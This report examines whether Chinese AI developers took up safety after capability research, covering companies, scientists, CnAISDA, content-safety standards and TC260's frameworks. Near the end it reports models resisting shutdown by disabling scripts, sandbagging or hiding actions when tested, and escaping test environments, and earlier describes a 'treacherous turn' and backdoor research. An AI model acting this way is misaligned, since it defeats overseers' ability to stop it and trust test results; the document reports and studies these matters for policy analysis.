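# Whether and why Chinese AI developers turned to safety later than to capability research

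## The claim, the terms and the organisations involved

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese firms entered the field in large numbers after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By January 2025, two Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had models that competed with OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests. Public evidence that such companies were checking their models for large-scale dangers, or had rules for withholding a model, mostly came later. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that makes public download of its future advanced models depend on a risk assessment, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

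The statement that Chinese developers built capable models first and turned to safety afterwards combines two claims. The first is that Chinese organisations did research on making models more powerful before they did research on making them safe. The second is that they did both kinds of research before they adopted rules for themselves, such as a published safety policy or conditions for releasing a model. Safety research doesn't always lead to such rules, since a laboratory might publish safety papers for years without ever committing to withhold a model.

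### The organisations

"Chinese organisations" is a loose term that covers start-ups, internet giants, state laboratories and standards committees. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a start-up that builds the GLM models. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, was founded in 2023. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT took off, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a newsletter account of visits in spring 2026. Moonshot, a start-up that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as Alibaba-sponsored, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops Hunyuan.

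The other four organisations research AI, test it or set standards for it rather than sell chatbots. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed institution that publishes some of the most technical safety research in the country by volume. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and much of what foreigners know about Chinese safety work comes from its surveys. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank inside the industry ministry that also tests models. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the main AI safety standards. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the American policy institute IAPS, identifies CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and TC260 as doing work similar to that of the British and American government safety institutes.

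### Who has made the claim

No prominent researcher seems to have argued outright for either claim about Chinese organisations in general, though some narrower remarks point the same way.

Matt Sheehan comes closest among scholars to stating the claim about research. He studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) wrote that university groups produced much of China's technical work on frontier safety, including papers on core safety problems, with "relatively little safety work published by China’s leading AI companies". He called this a notable contrast with American companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes frontier safety research as a newer field in China than in the United States. Both remarks compare the two countries,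 but neither gives the order in which a Chinese company took up capability and safety research.

Money may partly explain the contrast. Fu Jie, a safety researcher and visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone, a Chinese English-language magazine, that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding, especially from industry. This is one researcher's estimate, but it fits Sheehan's description of a field that companies had largely left to academics.

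Visitors to the companies in 2026 came closer to describing a sequence in which capability came first and safety later. In his Lingua Sinica account, Alex Colville found a "deal-with-it-later pragmatism" at every laboratory on his tour. Technicians at Moonshot told the group that safety research was "overrated", and that the company had too little computing power to need to study the dangers of superintelligence. Colville warns that his hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. He also found engineers who had been working for months on agents (AI systems that act on their own) that tried to hack websites, before regulators had issued any guidance on the problem. These companies had therefore already started work on existing faults while putting off work on future dangers.

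Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, reached a similar view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, recorded after a two-week trip in July 2026. He thought the start-ups were mostly racing to catch up, while established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work. He suggested this was perhaps because they had more to lose, but said he could not identify the reason with confidence.

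*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the claim about governance most plainly. It said that Chinese companies should test new models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them and follow published safety policies, but were doing neither. Labenz added that the Chinese companies which had promised such policies at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 had still not published them. If both are right, the companies lacked governance of their own. The full claim also requires that they had done safety research in the meantime, which this evidence does not establish.

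The cruder claim that China does not care about AI safety at all is common in American policy arguments, and Labenz made his episode to rebut it. That claim is separate from the one about timing, because a company can turn to safety late and still take it seriously.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Part of the disagreement over timing is about vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that it forms the second half of the terms for national security (国家安全) and cybersecurity (网络安全). Chinese speakers also use it for "AI safety" in the sense used at international summits. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context does not make clear which is meant.

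For years senior Communist Party leaders have used a stock phrase about ensuring that AI is *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable. Sheehan concluded from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though an English reader could easily take the phrase for a worry about AI escaping human control.

### Content safety and severe risks

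Content safety means preventing a model from producing forbidden, harmful or politically sensitive output. Severe risks are large-scale harms from capable models: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

China's national standard for generative AI services, published in March 2025, is a good example of content safety. It lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Writing for the China Media Project that year, Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for Uyghur cultural preservation. Sample questions written to accompany the standard treat such preservation efforts as "undermining national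 unity". The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and replied with a set text about the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones.

One severe risk is that a model could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Passing a content check is almost no evidence that a model lacks this ability, because a model that repeats the official line on Xinjiang may contain a great deal of information about virology or very little.

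Some Chinese documents cover both kinds of safety but treat them very differently. TC260's technical document of February 2024 listed more than 30 risks for developers to screen for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its translation that these include how a model answers questions about China's political system. The document also advised developers to pay close attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and misuse for biological or chemical weapons. Ng pointed out in *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk based on Concordia AI's research, that the document set no concrete testing requirements for these long-term risks, and that the first draft of the later national standard did not specify them.

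### How the answer changes with the meaning

China did not come late to AI safety if *anquan* means security in the broad sense. The think tank CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, which DigiChina judges was before the international AI safety community had come together. The excerpts from CAICT's white paper in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) trace public concern about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in 1942 to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017.

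Chinese companies were also early on content safety, because the government required it. Since July 2023, developers of public chatbots have had to register with the government, test their models against a question bank and give regulators access before release. AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Labenz says that for about six months in 2023 the government kept finished chatbots off the market while officials wrote the standards.

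If government rules count as governance, the claim about governance has the order backwards, because binding rules on content arrived before most Chinese companies had published anything on severe risks. The claim makes sense only for rules that developers adopt for themselves.

Whether Chinese AI developers came late to research on severe risks depends on whether the term includes universities as well as companies. Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety papers, which The Cognitive Revolution cites, recorded a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Most came from universities. Labenz thinks Chinese academics took up the subject faster than American academics did, but later than the independent American nonprofits that started the field, which have no real equivalent in China. The companies appear to have started later. Concordia AI's July 2026 report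 reviewed ten major Chinese developers and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release.

The same uncertainty applies to the safety pledge that leading Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as agreement with Western developers about catastrophic risk, while Colville read it as mainly a promise about political content.

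### Tests, frameworks and open weights

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Whether the model refuses is a separate question, because training or an added filter can make a fully capable model decline, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Ordinary benchmarks are not enough either. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that evaluators have to ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, as well as whether it can complete a task. For Claude 4 Opus, for example, the American company Anthropic ran a trial of how much the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon, and had outside experts probe it. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists those tests in its comparison and has "None"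 for DeepSeek's R1 model under biology and chemistry.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The elements they share include capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, limits on how people can use it, and conditions under which the company will halt a deployment. Even the fuller American frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

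Open weights are model parameters that a developer releases for download, so that others can run and alter the model outside the developer's control. Most leading Chinese models are released this way. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter answers and ban users, but it can't do either for downloaded copies. Shakeel Hashim argues in *The problem with DeepSeek* (Transformer newsletter, December 2025) that users can trivially remove any remaining guardrails and that nobody can recall the files after release. People whom Labenz met in China were less worried. They told him that the newest models are so large that only organisations with substantial hardware can run them, and that regulators can supervise the services those organisations offer. This argument is somewhat persuasive for lone amateurs, but much less so for well-funded criminal groups or foreign states.

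### The four steps

Four steps, all visible from outside, mark how far a developer has turned to safety in the sense of severe risks:

1. It signs a pledge.
2. It publishes test results for a named model.
3. It publishes a safety framework.
4. It changes a release because of risk, for example by delaying a model, removing a capability or keeping the weights back.

These steps need not come in this order. Signing a commitment takes little effort, but changing a release can drive away users and damage a company's reputation, especially if the company built its following on free downloads. This fourth step is therefore the strongest evidence that safety has affected a decision.

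However, these are all public acts, and a company can do a lot of safety work privately. Hashim found no mention of pre-deployment safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, but allowed that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. One developer told Colville that his or her team had built an internal safety framework, drawing partly on METR's work, which the company's publications did not reveal. CAICT tests Chinese models for risks but reports most of its results anonymously, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a newsletter issue with translated extracts. Labenz suspects that some companies regard setting standards as the government's job and would think it presumptuous to publish their own.

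Counts of published results therefore measure disclosure. One example is the research firm SemiAnalysis's finding that safety tests had been published for 3.6% of 857 Chinese models, relayed in Actualno's Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Private assurances are no stronger as evidence. Executives at one large technology company insisted to Labenz that they cared about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but he could not check this. A publication date shows only that a company had begun the work by then, and it may have started well before.

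## How Chinese scientists and policy advisers took up AI risk

Chinese scientists publicly discussed the dangers of advanced AI years before Chinese companies did. They have written about them since at least 2015, when nobody in the country was building large language models and the subject was mostly speculation about a distant future.

### Writing on superintelligence before ChatGPT

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article in 2015 about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his argument. Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to building such a machine by imitating the brain, either physically or in simulation. He expected it to run without pause, cooperate with other machines at any scale and improve its own design. Writers on AI risk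 usually give these abilities as reasons for alarm, but Huang was mostly hopeful, though he conceded that he couldn't tell whether people would meet angels or devils. He thought a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity might merge with it.

Six years later, in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), Huang and six co-authors wrote directly about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle every kind of intelligent task instead of just one. They named three sources of risk. First, people can't explain how a model reaches its answers, so they can judge a medical system, for instance, only by how often it is right. Second, algorithms and hardware can fail in conditions that their designers did not foresee. Third, a system that became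 conscious and rewrote its own rules for improvement could develop beyond human understanding.

Their most interesting argument is that an AGI's good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was more capable than its testers. They compared the relationship between people and an AGI to that between an employer and an agent, except that an AGI could work out a separate strategy for each situation. It could therefore behave well during testing and betray people later, which they called a "treacherous turn". They proposed explicit rules on what a system may do, outside monitoring that could interrupt it, common technical standards, and choosing its motives before it became too powerful to correct.

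These proposals are inconsistent. As the newsletter essay points out, the paper treats consciousness as something to develop in one passage and as the source of danger in another. It also calls evolutionary algorithms (which improve a program by trial and selection) a feasible way to give AGI human values, but soon afterwards concludes that only a full emulation of the brain would work. The paper shows that its authors knew the main problems, but it is hard to see how a laboratory could have followed their proposals.

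The paper mattered more because one of its co-authors was Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory. According to Sheehan, Gao had also led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. He and his co-authors warned that a self-improving AGI would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

The paper also stated that China lagged behind the international frontier in research on AGI's dangers because its universities and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to making it safe. It did not establish which kind of research came first, but this was senior Chinese scientists' judgement of their own field more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

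### From scientists to government advisers

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. It profiles four people who brought this concern into policy.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2019 she led the drafting of principles under which AI should be *anquan* and controllable. *Anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure", so it is hard to say how far she had severe risks in mind at that point.

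Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, chaired an expert committee of the science ministry. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan considers this the first hint of worries about frontier AI in policy documents, although the norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry.

Andrew Yao, also at Tsinghua, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. He said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", either by the machines themselves or by malicious people using them.

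Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

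In October 2023 Yao and Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in writing *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*. The paper called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Shortly afterwards, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for Chinese and Western scientists that he helps to convene. The participants signed a statement calling for coordinated safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled AI development. A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a statement listing red lines that AI development should not cross. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, a leading Chinese start-up, signed it, publicly acknowledging severe risks two months before his company made any pledge.

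Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier safety.

These people's opinions mattered because China's technology policymakers draw on academic advice. Sheehan explains that academics usually fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders are less willing than their American counterparts to join public debate and less able to shape it. A professor's concerns may therefore reach a ministry before they reach a company. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. By March 2026 he was chairing a new AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he used the group's first meeting to call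 for anticipating frontier risks.

Public statements by Chinese scientists need careful reading because most avoid contradicting the party's line. The newsletter essay also suggests that some scientists may discuss AI safety to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists. But it argues that the statements are probably not a show for foreigners, since most of the sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences.

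### The growth of technical research

Statements of concern take less work than research, and most of the research came later. Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety from roughly spring to autumn 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six months, to May 2024. That is about 130 papers in a little over a year. By mid-2026 the rate was 50 to 60 a month, three to four times the rate in the six months to May 2024. The Cognitive Revolution's figure for 2023 is lower than Concordia AI's own average for that year, so the early growth was probably less steep than the podcast suggests.

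Some of the growth in Concordia AI's count of safety papers must come from the spread of large models. Concordia AI included papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution, but only if they studied large models or AI models for scientific research. It left out safety work on smaller models, so a researcher who had spent years studying how to fool image classifiers and then began studying how to fool chatbots would enter the count without having changed subject.

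The count also covers far more than severe risks. It includes work on watermarking AI-generated text, detecting deepfakes and planting hidden triggers in shopping agents. Other papers come much closer to the dangers that Huang and Yao described:

- Tianjin University researchers built tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models.
- Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how people might misuse scientific AI in chemistry.
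- Shanghai AI Laboratory published a set of test questions that covers biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

Concordia AI noted that such work was growing, whereas earlier Chinese tests had focused on toxicity, bias and content. It found relatively little work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, even though Huang and his co-authors had put that problem first in 2021.

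Concordia AI also identified 11 key research groups, most of them in universities. To qualify, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors (who usually guide the work) on at least three of the papers. The earlier list, from October 2023, had 13 groups but was based on a much looser standard.

At least two large Chinese companies were also doing some safety research by early 2024. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a Responsible AI team on the list. The Center for AI Safety included one of the team's papers, on making a language model "unlearn" unwanted material, in its selection of the best safety papers of 2023. Researchers at Tencent's WeChat worked with Peking University on the shopping-agent attacks. However, hidden triggers and unlearning are also ordinary product concerns. ByteDance's example gives some support to the idea that research comes before governance,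 since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a new safety department at the company only in October 2026.

The leader of an organisation can also worry about AI for years without much change in the organisation's research. Huang Tiejun went on to lead the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2018 that built Wudao, one of China's first large language models. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He has also called for spending as much effort on AI's risks as on its development, though he doubted this would happen. According to the newsletter essay, his academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

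### Scientists who thought the danger remote

Some Chinese researchers objected to talk of superintelligence as soon as it became popular. In February 2015 a Chinese translation of an American blog post on the subject spread widely on WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015) responded with *Singularity Theory*, a column he wrote from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. He complained that the post relied on hand-drawn charts with no real data behind them, and asked whether the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake people, was a scientific theory or junk science.

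Deng Zhidong, a professor at Tsinghua, was also sceptical when *Science & Technology Review* (2016) interviewed him after the program AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion. He argued that AI had become good at perception tasks such as recognising images and speech, but that research on anything like human thought was still struggling. Both men's objections were reasonable for the systems of their day, but we can infer little from them about how either would assess a model from 2026.

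Zhang Bo disagrees about which risks deserve attention. He helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, and according to the newsletter essay he was calling the control of AI an immediate worry before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only once they became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones, by which he meant neural networks that behave unpredictably. He was worried about deepfake fraud and dismissed the danger of someone using AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress present faults.

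Gao Wen's position shows that the two camps overlap. At the same 2024 conference where Yao talked of humanity being eliminated, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. This weakens the case for acting soon, but is consistent with his 2021 paper because a distant event can still be catastrophic. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank with a similar view. The think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. It gave more practical attention to present misuse, and found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

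By 2026, AI agents had made control a less remote concern. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, discussed how to limit the risks from agents in an interview that China Daily excerpted as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

These are all prominent people who chose to speak. Only a survey with a known sample could show how many working researchers agree with Yao or with Zhang.

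### How the advisers built CnAISDA

The advisers' main achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and invited China despite objections. China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States used the summit to announce the first government AI safety institutes, which prompted some of the Chinese experts following these events to want one for China.

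The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after a comment from Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk. In July the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions of their own, and websites appeared whose creators claimed to represent the Chinese institute. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement.

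CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The timing was favourable because one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos a few weeks earlier, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports. The network's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A document it circulated at the launch called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

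Fu Ying introduced the network to foreign readers in a newspaper article and wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government provided it. They suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body. In the same article, Fu defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings. She granted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. China's most prominent safety advocates therefore do not necessarily favour keeping model weights private.

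CnAISDA was small when Singer and colleagues described it in June 2025. It had no visible staff or budget of its own, its contact address was at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It also tested models itself, which CnAISDA showed few signs of starting to do.

Singer and colleagues offer several reasons why the network focuses on engagement abroad. A network could represent China in international talks without the government choosing among rival institutions. It also placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers at a time when the government wanted AI to drive economic growth. They think the government was probably motivated more by securing a place in global discussions than by fear of catastrophe. The network's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development"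 in English and after it in Chinese.

Some members of CnAISDA, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, were already testing models, which also helps explain why the network did not build a laboratory of its own. It doesn't explain why nobody gave the network authority to require tests or act on the results. CnAISDA gained some presence in China in July 2025, when it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned at the session that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

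### How far academics were ahead of companies

Academics paid attention to AI risk before companies acted on it, though the size of the gap depends on the starting point. The earliest clear company-level step on severe risks came in May 2024, when Zhipu signed an international safety pledge in Seoul. That was about three years after the 2021 paper, which discussed how to control advanced AI and warned that China was neglecting the problem. Huang's superbrain article came nine years before the pledge, but it is a worse starting point because it proposed no safety work.

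Even three years overstates how long companies delayed. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, and few Chinese firms had a model worth testing for severe risks before then. Measured from spring 2023, when ChatGPT had made the subject urgent and Concordia AI's count begins, academics were ahead of the first company pledge by about a year.

Chinese companies have been slower to fulfil safety commitments than to sign them. In 2025, four years after the 2021 paper, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although it added that compliance was patchy worldwide.

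Company leaders probably knew what the academics were saying. Graduates of the selective computer science programme that Yao founded at Tsinghua have started some of China's leading AI companies, and Zhang Peng himself signed the scientists' red lines. Zhipu's pledge two months later suggests that the dialogues may have influenced at least one company, but the timing is weak evidence that they did. The advisers had more visible success with the government, which by 2021 had adopted their language about human control in a non-binding document.

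## Government rules, from content control in 2023 to loss of control in 2026

China's first binding rules on chatbots, in 2023, dealt with what chatbots could tell the public. In 2024, officials began writing about AI escaping human control, mostly in documents that put no legal duty on developers.

### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in 2023. As Yu explains in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, the rules require such services to "uphold core socialist values" and ban content that subverts state authority or threatens national security. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, a developer must pass a security evaluation and register its algorithm with the CAC.

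The duty falls mainly on services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. A company can't offer such a service to the Chinese public without the CAC's approval. By early 2024 the regulator had approved 40 models and applications, including 14 in January. The delay Labenz described ended when the rules took effect in August 2023 and companies released several major products, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

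Yu thinks developers of approved chatbots probably train the model to give politically acceptable answers and also add a filter that makes the user start a new conversation if a banned word appears in the question or the answer.

However, the approval covers only the service, not the model's weights. Many Chinese companies also uploaded their models to Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site that China blocks, and Yu found the versions there less restricted. She asked Alibaba's model whether people should be able to mock national leaders without being punished. The version on Hugging Face answered that the freedom to mock them was a fundamental right, while the version on a Chinese platform answered that it depended on the country's political system. The rules therefore gave the government much more control over what Chinese users saw than over what companies released abroad.

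### What a company has to test

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the tests in detail. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in CSET's translation, describes it as supporting registration and testing. A company that wants approval therefore has good reason to follow it.

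To register a text chatbot that works in Chinese and English, a company starts with the training data. It must sample each source before collecting from it, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then samples the data again after collection.

Next, the company writes its test questions. The main bank must have at least 2,000, with 50 or more for each of the 17 risks under the headings of socialist values and discrimination, and 20 or more for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can decide which risks the other 870 cover. The company also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week.

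The company must then reach these pass marks:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
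| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 15 |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive. It includes questions the chatbot should answer about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The company also needs a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after each important update.

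These numbers make sense for offensive or politically unwelcome content, where a regulator can tolerate some mistakes, but they would be a poor safeguard against severe risks. A chatbot could fully answer one in ten questions about making a pathogen and still meet a 90% pass mark, although a single good answer might be enough to cause harm. The 31 risks also don't explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An assessor might count a dangerous answer as "other content prohibited by laws", but the company doesn't have to ask the chatbot a question that would produce one.

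The standard does cover some technical security. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for malicious inputs and keep their training systems separate from those that serve users.

Chinese developers did a lot of content safety work early on because they could not launch a chatbot without it. By early 2024, when Yu compared the companies' technical reports, DeepSeek had set up a group of twenty people to write safety test cases. The group reworded its questions so that users could not easily trick the model into an unsafe answer. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud later helped to draft the national standard. These companies had staff and routines for testing models, but a team that checks for political content would need quite different expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

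CSET doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they release new models.

### Which measures bind developers

Severe risks entered official documents mainly through advice, speeches and plans for future standards. The following measures differ a lot in legal force:

| Date | Measure | What it covers | Force |
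|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Content, security evaluation and registration | Binding |
| September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | TC260's Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | A wide range of AI risks, including loss of control | Guidance |
| February 2025 | Politburo study session | AI as a matter of public security | Political direction |
| April 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025 | Mostly content safety | Recommended, but used for registration |
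| February 2026 | CAICT's Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Includes deception and loss of control | Voluntary |
| March 2026 | TC260's AI safety working group | Drafting of standards | Depends on each standard |
| April 2026 | Ethics review measures | Research projects | Binding |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Includes "operational loss of control" | Policy document |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference | Human control of AI | Political direction |
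| Still in draft in September 2026 | National standard on agent safety | Safety of AI agents | Mandatory once issued |

None of the binding measures appears to require a dangerous-capability test. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China's approach to frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). She said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on timely reporting to the government.

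### Loss of control in three versions of the Governance Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, under the CAC's guidance. CNA identifies it as the first Chinese framework to explicitly describe a future loss of control. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

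In version 2.0, in September 2025, TC260 made the scenario more specific, suggesting that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first. It also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its principles. According to a later commentary on the CAC's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Both of these versions described a possible future. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, also described things that models had reportedly already done. Some models had kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others had recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hidden what they had done. Still others had broken out of a test environment and entered real computer systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded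 that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model or to trust the results of a safety test. Huang Tiejun and his co-authors had raised the problem of trusting test results in 2021.

TC260 also wrote in the preface that models were beginning to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed human control. Elsewhere it called for research into shared international rules on catastrophic AI risk.

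TC260 does not always make clear what it means by loss of control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguished between a machine no longer following rules or its users' wishes and people no longer being able to manage it at all. An office agent that deletes the wrong files fits the first meaning, and a self-improving system that nobody can stop fits the second. Version 3.0 covers both. Its principle on human control gives agents' misbehaviour as the leading example, while its preface is closer to the second, catastrophic meaning.

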